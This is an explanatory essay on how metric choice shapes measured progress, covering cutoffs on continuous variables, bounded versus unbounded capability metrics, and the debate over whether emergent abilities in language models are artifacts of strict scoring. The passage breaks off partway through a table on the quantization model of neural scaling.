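Even when a cutoff suits a decision, applying it before analyzing the data can discard useful information. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) examines the common medical practice of splitting patients into "high" and "low" groups. Splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median loses as much information as discarding a third of the data, and for an exponentially distributed measurement the loss is about half.

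Royston and colleagues illustrated the consequences of splitting a variable into two groups with a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a liver disease. Blood bilirubin strongly predicted how long patients survived, and by chance it differed somewhat between the treated and untreated groups. When the researchers corrected for this with bilirubin split at the median, the death rate was 24% lower in the treated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). When they used the logarithm of bilirubin instead, it was 39% lower, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.014). They call the imbalance in this trial rather extreme, so most studies would show a smaller effect. But a split also hides the shape of the relation. The full data clearly ruled out a straight line for bilirubin and fitted a logarithm well.

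Analysts who look for the best cutoff by trying every possible split and keeping the most convincing one will find a "significant" effect 25–50% of the time when none exists, instead of the intended 5%. The cutoff they find can also depend on what else is in the analysis. In the liver data, the best cutoff for age was 45 years when the researchers considered age on its own, but 65 when they took other factors into account.

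In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) accept that doctors need labels such as "hypertensive" when treating patients. They object to using the labels in research, because doing so makes two people just either side of a cutoff look very different. The 2006 study of the liver trial recommends keeping every measurement continuous, combining them into one risk score, and dividing patients into groups only at the end. An AI developer could do the same by recording how far a model got on each task and applying a cutoff only when deciding whether to release the model.

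Cutoffs also distort comparisons between groups over time. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, most US states judged schools by the percentage of pupils who scored above a "proficient" cutoff. Ho (2008) criticised this statistic in *The problem with "proficiency"* because the trends and gaps it shows depend on where the cutoff lies. In the invented example below, scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Group A starts with an average of 50 and group B with an average of 40, and then every pupil gains exactly 5 points.

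| Cutoff | Group A above cutoff | Group B above cutoff | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84%, then 93% | 50%, then 69% | Narrows from 34 to 24 points |
| 50 | 50%, then 69% | 16%, then 31% | Widens from 34 to 38 points |
| 60 | 16%, then 31% | 2%, then 7% | Widens from 14 to 24 points |

If every pupil gains 5 points, the gap between the two groups' averages stays at 10 points. The percentage above a cutoff rises by the share of pupils who were less than 5 points below it, so the group with more pupils just below the cutoff appears to improve faster. A state with a low cutoff would therefore report a narrowing gap, and a state with a high cutoff would report a widening one, after identical changes in learning.

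The Shanker Institute's *If Your Evidence Is Changes In Proficiency Rates* criticises officials for treating changes in these rates as evidence that a policy works. The cutoff can also change what teachers do, because a school's proficiency rate doesn't rise when a very weak pupil improves but stays below the cutoff. In *Beyond the Bubble*, Ho points to growing evidence that schools concentrated on pupils just below the proficient level, who then made disproportionate gains.

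### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues apply the value-based approach to the question of who will have the most capable AI models. They compare the two developers introduced earlier, one at the frontier whose spending grows exponentially and one with a fixed budget. The researchers measure each developer's effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the gains from better hardware and algorithms. They estimate that it grows about 11-fold a year for the frontier developer and almost 4-fold for the other.

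Let P(C) be a model's performance on some metric as a function of its effective compute C. The researchers require P to be smooth and never to fall as C rises. Suppose both developers start at C₀, and each year one multiplies its effective compute by b and the other by a, where b > a > 1. After t years, the gap between them is P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀). A metric is **meek** if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every choice of a, b and C₀, and **mighty** otherwise. The names come from an earlier argument by some of the same researchers that "meek" models, trained on small budgets, would inherit the earth.

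Every metric with an upper limit is meek. Both developers approach the same maximum value of P, as with the success rates in the earlier projection, so the gap between them must shrink to zero. This applies to any test scored from 0 to 100%.

A metric without an upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. If P = ln C, the gap is t·(ln b − ln a), which increases every year. If P = ln(ln C), the gap is ln[(t·ln b + ln C₀) / (t·ln a + ln C₀)]. As t grows, C₀ stops mattering and the gap approaches ln(ln b / ln a), which is about 0.6 for the growth rates above, so this metric is only just mighty. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek exactly when P(C) / ln(ln C) tends to zero, provided that its growth relative to ln(ln C) eventually either keeps rising or keeps falling. Squaring C, from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, adds only 0.69 to ln(ln C). Few unbounded metrics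 that people use are likely to grow more slowly than this, so in practice the main question is whether the metric has an upper limit.

The appropriate form can differ between two people who use the same models for the same work. The researchers describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks her agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so she will eventually notice little difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants to give his agent the longest task it can complete with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps benefiting from the frontier model.

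Error rates can be read in the same two ways. Fogelson and colleagues assume that a small error rate ε falls as a power of effective compute, ε ≈ k·C^(−α) (the next section discusses why). The number of nines, log₁₀(1/ε), is then α·log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(k). It rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, so it is mighty, while accuracy is meek. On one widely used estimate of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so adding a nine takes about three million times as much. The table shows an invented case with faster progress, in which the leader gains a nine every two years and the follower gains one every four.

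| Years | Leader's accuracy | Follower's accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 96.8% | 2.2 points | 0.5 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points | 1 |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 2 |

For the company with 10,000 emails a month, the leader gives about 90 fewer wrong answers a month than the follower in year 4, but only about 10 fewer in year 8. Accuracy is therefore the right metric, and the follower has nearly caught up. Nines would be the right metric if each business automated a process only once the error rate fell below its own tolerance, and if as many businesses had tolerances between 1% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 0.01%. Each additional nine would then bring in the same number of customers, and the leader would always have some customers the follower could not serve.

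This last argument works only while there are customers with stricter tolerances left to win. If no business needs more than seven nines, the value of reliability has a ceiling, and the follower eventually reaches it. The power law may also break down if some errors are unavoidable, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, and the number of nines would then level off too. An unbounded formula therefore doesn't prove that a lead will be worth something forever.

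### How the form reverses a policy

Suppose a government restricts a rival country's access to advanced chips, which slows the growth of the rival's effective compute without stopping it. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the restriction can maintain a lasting gap if the capability in question has no ceiling in the terms that matter. If it has a ceiling, the restriction only delays the rival, which eventually catches up.

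The same choice affects domestic regulation. With an unbounded metric, a few wealthy developers keep capabilities that nobody else has. A regulator can concentrate on those developers, but they may also be able to dictate terms to everyone else. With a bounded metric, frontier-level capabilities spread to many developers, so a regulator needs either all of them to cooperate or some way to enforce the rules through hardware.

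For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm may come once a model crosses a certain level, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A threshold suits this kind of harm. Because the level is fixed, developers with small budgets would eventually reach it too, even if only frontier developers can today. A cyberattacker's success may instead depend on the number of targets or on staying ahead of defenders, neither of which has an obvious ceiling. Harm can also grow while the failure rate on a safety test stays low, if each failure does more damage as models become more capable.

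These conclusions are about the very long run. On a meek metric, the gap between the developers first grows and then shrinks, and the theorem doesn't determine when it starts to shrink. A government planning for the next five years needs an estimate of the gap over that period, whichever class the metric belongs to. The classification also leaves out rewards that depend only on rank. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it every year, even when the lead is too small to matter for anything else.

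### Choosing a form without knowing the users' costs

Deriving a metric's form from its value to users is straightforward when there is one user whose losses are known. Most published scores have many users with different losses, and nobody has asked them what those losses are. Combining them into one score means weighing one person's losses against another's, which is an ethical question as well as a statistical one. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where accuracy gives wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release the same weight. Users' needs also change as models improve. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours may start leaving the agent alone for a whole day once it is reliable enough, and task length then matters more to her than accuracy.

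Sometimes one forecaster is better for every user. Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every cutoff from 0 to 1, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, she is better under every proper scoring rule, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how much each kind of error matters to each user. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used these diagrams to compare statistical models that predict an AI system's chance of completing a task from the time the task takes people. Their two new models did better than an existing method at nearly every cutoff above 40%. Someone who only delegates tasks with at least a 50% chance of success can therefore prefer the new models without stating a more exact cutoff.

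When the curves cross, knowing a plausible range of cutoffs can be enough to choose between models. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, but the usual proposals lie between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk, one of which they had adjusted to work well around 2%. The adjusted model's Brier score was 58% worse than those of the other three over all cutoffs, but 18% better within the range that doctors consider. Moderate changes to the limits of the range did not affect this ranking, but the adjusted model eventually comes last as the range widens towards all possible cutoffs.

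## Re-scoring the same outputs: how a metric can create a jump

Many tests of language models apply a cutoff to each answer, so a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, just as gibberish does. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether this scoring explained some charts in which larger models seemed to gain abilities suddenly. They could investigate without training new models, by rescoring existing models' answers with a different metric.

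### Abilities that seemed to arrive all at once

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of performance against training compute, scores stay close to the level of random guessing up to some critical scale, then rise well above that level. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did clearly better. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to score above near-zero on the same problems.

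The critical scale differed between families of models. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues therefore did not claim that an ability requires a particular size. They claimed that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models, which raised the worry that dangerous abilities might also arrive without warning.

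Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests to which many researchers contributed. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, proposed two measures for telling steady improvement from sudden improvement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Arrange the models by size, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then:

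- **Linearity** is I divided by the root mean square of the steps between neighbouring models, which a single large step can dominate.
- **Breakthroughness** is I divided by the root median square of those steps, which is roughly the size of a typical step.

The table applies them to three invented series of six models.

| Scores, from smallest model to largest | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
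| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 1.6, 3.1, 6.3, 12.5, 25, 50 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

The measures clearly separate the first two series, but both depend on the form of the score. The third series doubles at every step, so if we take logarithms, its steps become equal and both measures are 5, as they are for the first series. Coarse scoring also inflates breakthroughness. If a test is too hard for most of the models and more than half of the steps are exactly zero, the typical step is zero and breakthroughness is infinite.

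### From a smooth loss to an S-curve

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models improved on cross-entropy loss, a smoother measure, while their scores on the usual metrics stayed near chance. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this warning into a general explanation that starts with how the loss behaves.

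A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token. In many experiments the loss falls as a power of training compute C. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove, we can write

loss = A·C^(−α),

where A and α are positive constants. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−loss). If an answer has T tokens, the model gets each right independently, and the evaluator accepts only a perfect answer, then

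accuracy = (e^(−loss))^T = e^(−A·T·C^(−α)).

This is the rule p^L from the first section, with tokens as the steps. Plotting it against the logarithm of compute gives an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function, which is nearly flat at first, steepest at an accuracy of 37%, and flat again near 100%. In the made-up example below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | One token right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
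|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% | Almost never |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% | Almost never |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% | 37% |

As compute increases, the number of wrong tokens falls fastest at the start, while the share of perfect five-token answers barely rises with the first tenfold increase and rises much more with later ones. Schaeffer and colleagues call the number of wrong tokens a linear metric, meaning that it is linear in the error rate per token. It is not linear in compute or in the logarithm of compute.

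The last two columns contain the same numbers, shifted by two rows. Quadrupling the answer length has the same effect on accuracy as quadrupling the loss, which in this example is equivalent to using a hundredth of the compute. On a logarithmic compute axis, longer answers therefore delay the rise without making it steeper. Accuracy on short answers looks more gradual mainly because the smallest models are already partway up the curve.

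How steep the rise is depends on α. For small error rates, accuracy is roughly 1 − loss × T, so halving the errors means halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. The 90-fold figure from the previous section, which Fogelson and colleagues took from an estimate of how loss on general text falls with compute, implies that α is about 0.15. With that value, a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by at most about 13 percentage points, however long the answers are, which is too gradual to look like a jump. To reproduce the published charts, the loss on the tested answers must fall much faster than the loss on general text. This does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the power law only as an illustration. But it means that the metric explains only part of a steep rise, and the rapid fall in loss on that task needs a separate explanation.

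### Scoring the same arithmetic twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family because outsiders could query it. They asked four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required every digit to be right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer. On this metric, performance improved smoothly from the smallest model to the largest.

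The effect of answer length on scores also fitted the explanation. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length, as p^T requires, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it. This is stronger evidence than the smooth curve alone, because the researchers had derived both patterns from the per-token error rate.

One weakness of the experiment is that it used few models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. If most of an S-curve falls inside that gap, a line drawn across it will look like a jump. The gap could also hide a real jump in the edit distance.

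Switching from exact match to edit distance does more than change the scale, because edit distance uses information that exact match discards. If two models both score zero, they remain tied under every monotone transformation of accuracy, but edit distance can still show that one gets more digits right. Larger models made fewer digit errors while accuracy stayed near zero, and that ordering holds under any rescaling of edit distance, although the resulting curve may no longer be straight.

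### Which metrics show jumps

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They applied the breakthroughness formula to all the BIG-bench tasks and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Since a high score on this formula only suggests a jump, they also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. These abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact string match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple choice grade gives a model a mark if it assigns the correct option the highest probability.

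We would expect this concentration if the metrics created the jumps, but the count alone is weak evidence. Some of the 39 metrics, such as a score for gender bias, suit only a few tasks, so emergence had few chances to appear under them. The 92% figure would also be unsurprising if most tasks used those two metrics.

In a more convincing, direct comparison, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade had jumped and re-scored the model with the Brier score, the squared error discussed in the previous section. The jumps disappeared. Suppose a question has two options and five successive models give the correct one probabilities of 40%, 45%, 49%, 52% and 60%. The multiple choice grade is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, while the squared error falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.16.

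This comparison also answers an objection from Wei and colleagues. They had argued that a lack of partial credit could at best partly explain emergence, since emergence also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. But multiple-choice scoring also has a cutoff, even though the answer is a single letter.

However, a cutoff on each question does not guarantee a jump in the average score. When questions vary in difficulty, models cross the cutoff on them at different sizes, so the average rises gradually. It jumps only if models cross the cutoff on many questions at about the same size. That is plausible for a set of similar puzzles, but less so for an exam that mixes easy and hard questions from dozens of subjects.

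To show that a metric can produce a jump on its own, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In two other experiments, they gave networks credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row correctly, and accuracy again appeared to jump.

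These demonstrations prove that a strict metric is enough to create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The paper acknowledges this and states that it does not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the evidence supports the paper's more careful claim.

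The researchers also suspected that some reported jumps were due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are many combinations in which a sudden rise could appear. They put the number at around a million, although their own figures multiply to 88,000. Even 88,000 combinations are enough for a few noisy series to look like breakthroughs.

### Success rates too small to see

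A test that is too small can also hide progress. In the table above, the smallest model gets a five-token answer right 0.03% of the time. On a test of 200 questions, it would score zero in about 94 out of 100 attempts. The model ten times larger, at 1.8%, would typically get three or four answers right. On a chart, only the larger model would appear able to do the task, even though both have some chance of answering correctly.

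This problem is separate from the choice between a linear and a logarithmic form, and changing the form afterwards cannot fix it. If two models have true success rates of 0.001% and 0.03% and both score zero, no transformation of the scores can separate them. A logarithmic axis can't show these scores at all, because zero has no logarithm. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found that every GPT-3 model did better than chance, even when only exact answers counted.

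*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured very low success rates by having a model answer the same question repeatedly, usually until it had succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

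With rates above zero, Hu and colleagues could check the S-curve derived earlier. They used the number of parameters N in place of compute, so the formula is success = e^(−c·N^(−α)), with constants c and α. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(success)) = ln c − α·ln N,

which is a straight line if the horizontal axis is logarithmic. They trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted how often a model with 2.4 billion would succeed. The most detailed version of the method fits each question separately and uses the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never solve.

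| Test | Training data | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs | Mixture | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the four. A simpler method that fitted one curve to each whole test missed by between 9% and 21%. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would forecast a model a hundred times larger. Still, the researchers predicted the success rate itself, which is more useful than showing that some other score rises smoothly.

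The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options already succeeds 25% of the time and this noise hides small improvements. It also needs a very large number of attempts for hard tasks.

Some tasks also did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks, each with 20 questions, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, so the shape was unclear. The researchers could fit a curve to the faster growth afterwards, but did not claim to predict it.

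Tasks that require several correct steps can explain a long flat stretch followed by a rise, but they are unlikely to explain this faster growth. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula at its own pace, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Easy steps drive the early improvement, and the hardest steps then slow it.

### Exact answers and useful forecasts

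The main reply to re-scoring is that people often want exactly what the strict metric measures. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and will accept only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would do little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

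If the correct answer is 3,000, edit distance favours 9,000, which has one wrong digit, over 2,999, which has four, although an accountant or engineer would much rather have 2,999. Edit distance is good at revealing gradual change in a model's digits, but few people's losses are proportional to the number of wrong digits.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As she trains, the height she can jump grows gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Her coach should track the height to see whether training is working, but on race day it matters whether she clears the hurdle. The sharp rise is real for anyone who needs her to clear it.

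For addition, the smooth metric can forecast the strict one, because the chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly the chance of getting each digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits. Many other tasks don't divide into parts like this. As Windows on Theory notes, nobody may know how to break a complex task into predictable steps before someone has solved it. A developer could then predict a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

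In his essay, Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it predicted success on a strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Later that year, Hu and colleagues provided some evidence for small models and a few tasks. They too rejected a change of metric alone as an explanation, arguing that a smooth substitute gives little information about the exact-match score that evaluators care about. OpenAI had already reported that it could predict some of GPT-4's task results from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

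Critics also object that a smooth curve found after the fact predicts nothing. Any rising series becomes a straight line under some transformation, and an analyst with dozens of metrics to choose from can probably find one that rises smoothly or one that jumps. Test designers, by contrast, chose accuracy before they knew how scores would change with scale. Quanta Magazine reported a similar complaint from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who said the work of Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain which metrics would show jumps, or when.

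The objection is strong against a curve fitted to known results but weaker against edit distance and the Brier score, because neither was invented to remove a jump and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is ordinary. The derivation also shows in advance that metrics requiring many tokens to be right at once should rise late. It does not give the date, which depends on how fast the loss on a particular task will fall. A forecaster can answer the objection properly by naming the metric and the formula before the next model exists, predicting the model's score on the strict test, and publishing the error.

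Some defenders of the mirage argument blamed the horizontal axis instead. Charts of emergence usually put model size on a logarithmic axis, which squeezes the largest models together and makes a late rise look steeper. Wei redrew the arithmetic chart with a linear axis and still found the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic axis because developers increase model size by multiples (PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Each multiple is one decision for someone considering whether to train the next version, so spacing them equally is reasonable. Wei also gave examples in which the jump remained under smoother metrics, and the same could be true of tasks nobody has re-scored.

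Later research has treated the metric as one part of the explanation. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, lists a study of whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning, meaning the use of examples in the prompt. Fogelson and colleagues extended the derivation of Schaeffer and colleagues to explain why benchmark scores in general follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they assume that errors on different tokens are independent. They conclude that each halving of the error rate takes the same multiple of compute, but this holds only when errors are already rare.

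## Training experiments: jumps that remain and jumps that averages hide

When researchers re-score existing models, they are limited to the sizes a developer trained, usually with large gaps between sizes and one training run at each. Researchers who train their own models can fill the gaps, save copies throughout training, and repeat runs to see how much the outcome varies by chance. Some of these experiments found jumps that remain under smooth metrics, and others found that a smooth average can hide many abrupt changes.

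### A bend that three metrics share

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text, instead of model size or compute.

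On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as history and law), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems.

Multiple-choice accuracy applies a cutoff to each question, so Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two metrics that have no cutoff, the probability a model gives to the correct option and the Brier score summed over all four options. On both metrics, the models again began to do better than guessing at a loss of about 2.2.

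The three metrics bend together because none of them can get better than chance until the model's probabilities depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities p₁ to p₄ that don't depend on the right answer. Each option is correct equally often on these tests, so the average probability on the correct option is (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4, which is always 25%. Accuracy is also 25%. The average Brier score is 0.5 + p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄², which is never below 0.75.

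The Brier score fell somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, but the models were not getting better at the task. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither is more accurate than chance. Du and colleagues use this to challenge the re-scoring experiment in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth improvement among smaller models was mostly a change in how they guessed.

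A very shallow rise in accuracy could go unnoticed in the flat stretch, because chance variation gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU (14,042 questions) and 1.2 on C-Eval (1,346 questions). Du and colleagues also graded the mathematics problems by exact match, which can itself delay a visible rise, and didn't apply smooth metrics to them.

### What the horizontal axis changes

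Du and colleagues found that the three models' scores followed a single curve when plotted against loss, but separate curves on most tasks when plotted against compute. Loss is therefore the better predictor here, and it helps explain why a small model trained on a lot of text can overtake a larger one. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 despite using less compute.

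Changing the horizontal axis changes how long a flat stretch looks and how the rise after it curves, but it can't remove the flat stretch. Suppose a model's loss is 2.7, 2.2, 1.95 and 1.825 at 20, 400, 8,000 and 160,000 units of compute, and accuracy stays at 25% until the loss reaches 2.2, then rises one percentage point for every 0.01 fall in loss. Plotted against loss, accuracy is flat and then rises in a straight line. On a logarithmic compute axis, the rise slows down, because accuracy gains 25 points from the first 20-fold increase in compute after the flat stretch and 12.5 from the next. On a linear compute axis, the flat stretch takes up only the first 0.25% of the chart, so accuracy seems to rise from the beginning.

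Loss has drawbacks as an axis. Developers choose how much compute to buy, not what loss they get, so a forecast needs a second curve relating loss to compute. Loss also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so the value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. That definition doesn't require a jump, so it would include any ability that starts at the level of guessing and then improves gradually.

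### Two groups of training runs

Two training runs of the same design can differ because a number called a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small language models to do addition, using 200 seeds at each model size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

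An S-curve can create such groups by itself. If the runs' log-odds of success followed a normal distribution, which has a single peak, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the runs would score below 10%, a third above 90%, and a third in between.

The researchers therefore also used a score without a cutoff. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. They chose the worst token because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong but would barely change an average over 40 digits. A small change in the network's probabilities always makes a small change in this score. The runs still formed two groups. In the imagined example they would not have, because the failing runs would have spread over a wide range of losses instead of clustering around one value.

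When runs fall into two groups, the average over seeds can look very different from any single run. In the invented example below, successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 77% | 90% |

The mean rises by 17 points at every step, but no run scores near 43%. A researcher who trains one model of each size would probably see a jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In the addition experiment, the mean also rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped.

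If the share of successful runs changes quickly, the mean jumps too. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into correct English. Some other training sentences favoured the second rule. When the researchers raised the share of these to 10%, mean accuracy on test sentences like the unicorn one jumped from near 0% to 80%. Some seeds still scored 0%, while the rest scored 80–100%. The mean jumped because more networks adopted the second rule, not because all of them improved.

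The mean can fall while successful networks get better. When networks were trained to count, increasing their width initially lowered average accuracy on long sequences because fewer runs succeeded. Among the successful runs, accuracy kept rising with width.

These experiments also showed a sharp lower limit on size. Single-layer networks, however wide, never learned to count beyond the lengths in their training data. In the addition task, a high-scoring group appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A chart with one run per size could therefore show the ability first appearing at a size much larger than the smallest that can learn it.

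Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by taking a model with 0.5 billion parameters, replacing its final layer with random values 80 times, and retraining each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into a group with accuracy near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had only one peak.

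The copies near 0% had failed to answer in the required format, so this split mainly reflects learning how to take a multiple-choice test. Part of the bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU could have a similar cause, since a model has to connect each letter with its option before it can show what it knows. The metric would then have detected a real change in behaviour, but in a different ability from the one the test is meant to measure.

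Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer weaker evidence of a break. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write text in Shakespeare's style one character at a time, with five random seeds. Around epochs 230–250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data), the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss showed no break.

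Hong and Hong argue that the scoring cannot have caused the break, because several continuous measures changed at once. But all of these measures depend on a cutoff that sorts words into correct and incorrect. As with exact-match answers, steady improvement on single letters can therefore look like a late rise in correct words. Because the measures share the same labels, their agreement adds little evidence. Hong and Hong acknowledge that one small model and one text are a narrow basis for general claims.

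### A smooth curve made of a hundred steps

Individual skills can change suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta. The network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the pieces' frequency of use falls as a power of their rank, the average loss falls as a power of the number of pieces learned.

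Suppose the share of the text that requires the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k². Each example has a loss of 1 if the network lacks the required skill and 0 otherwise. The table covers the first 100 skills in an infinite list.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
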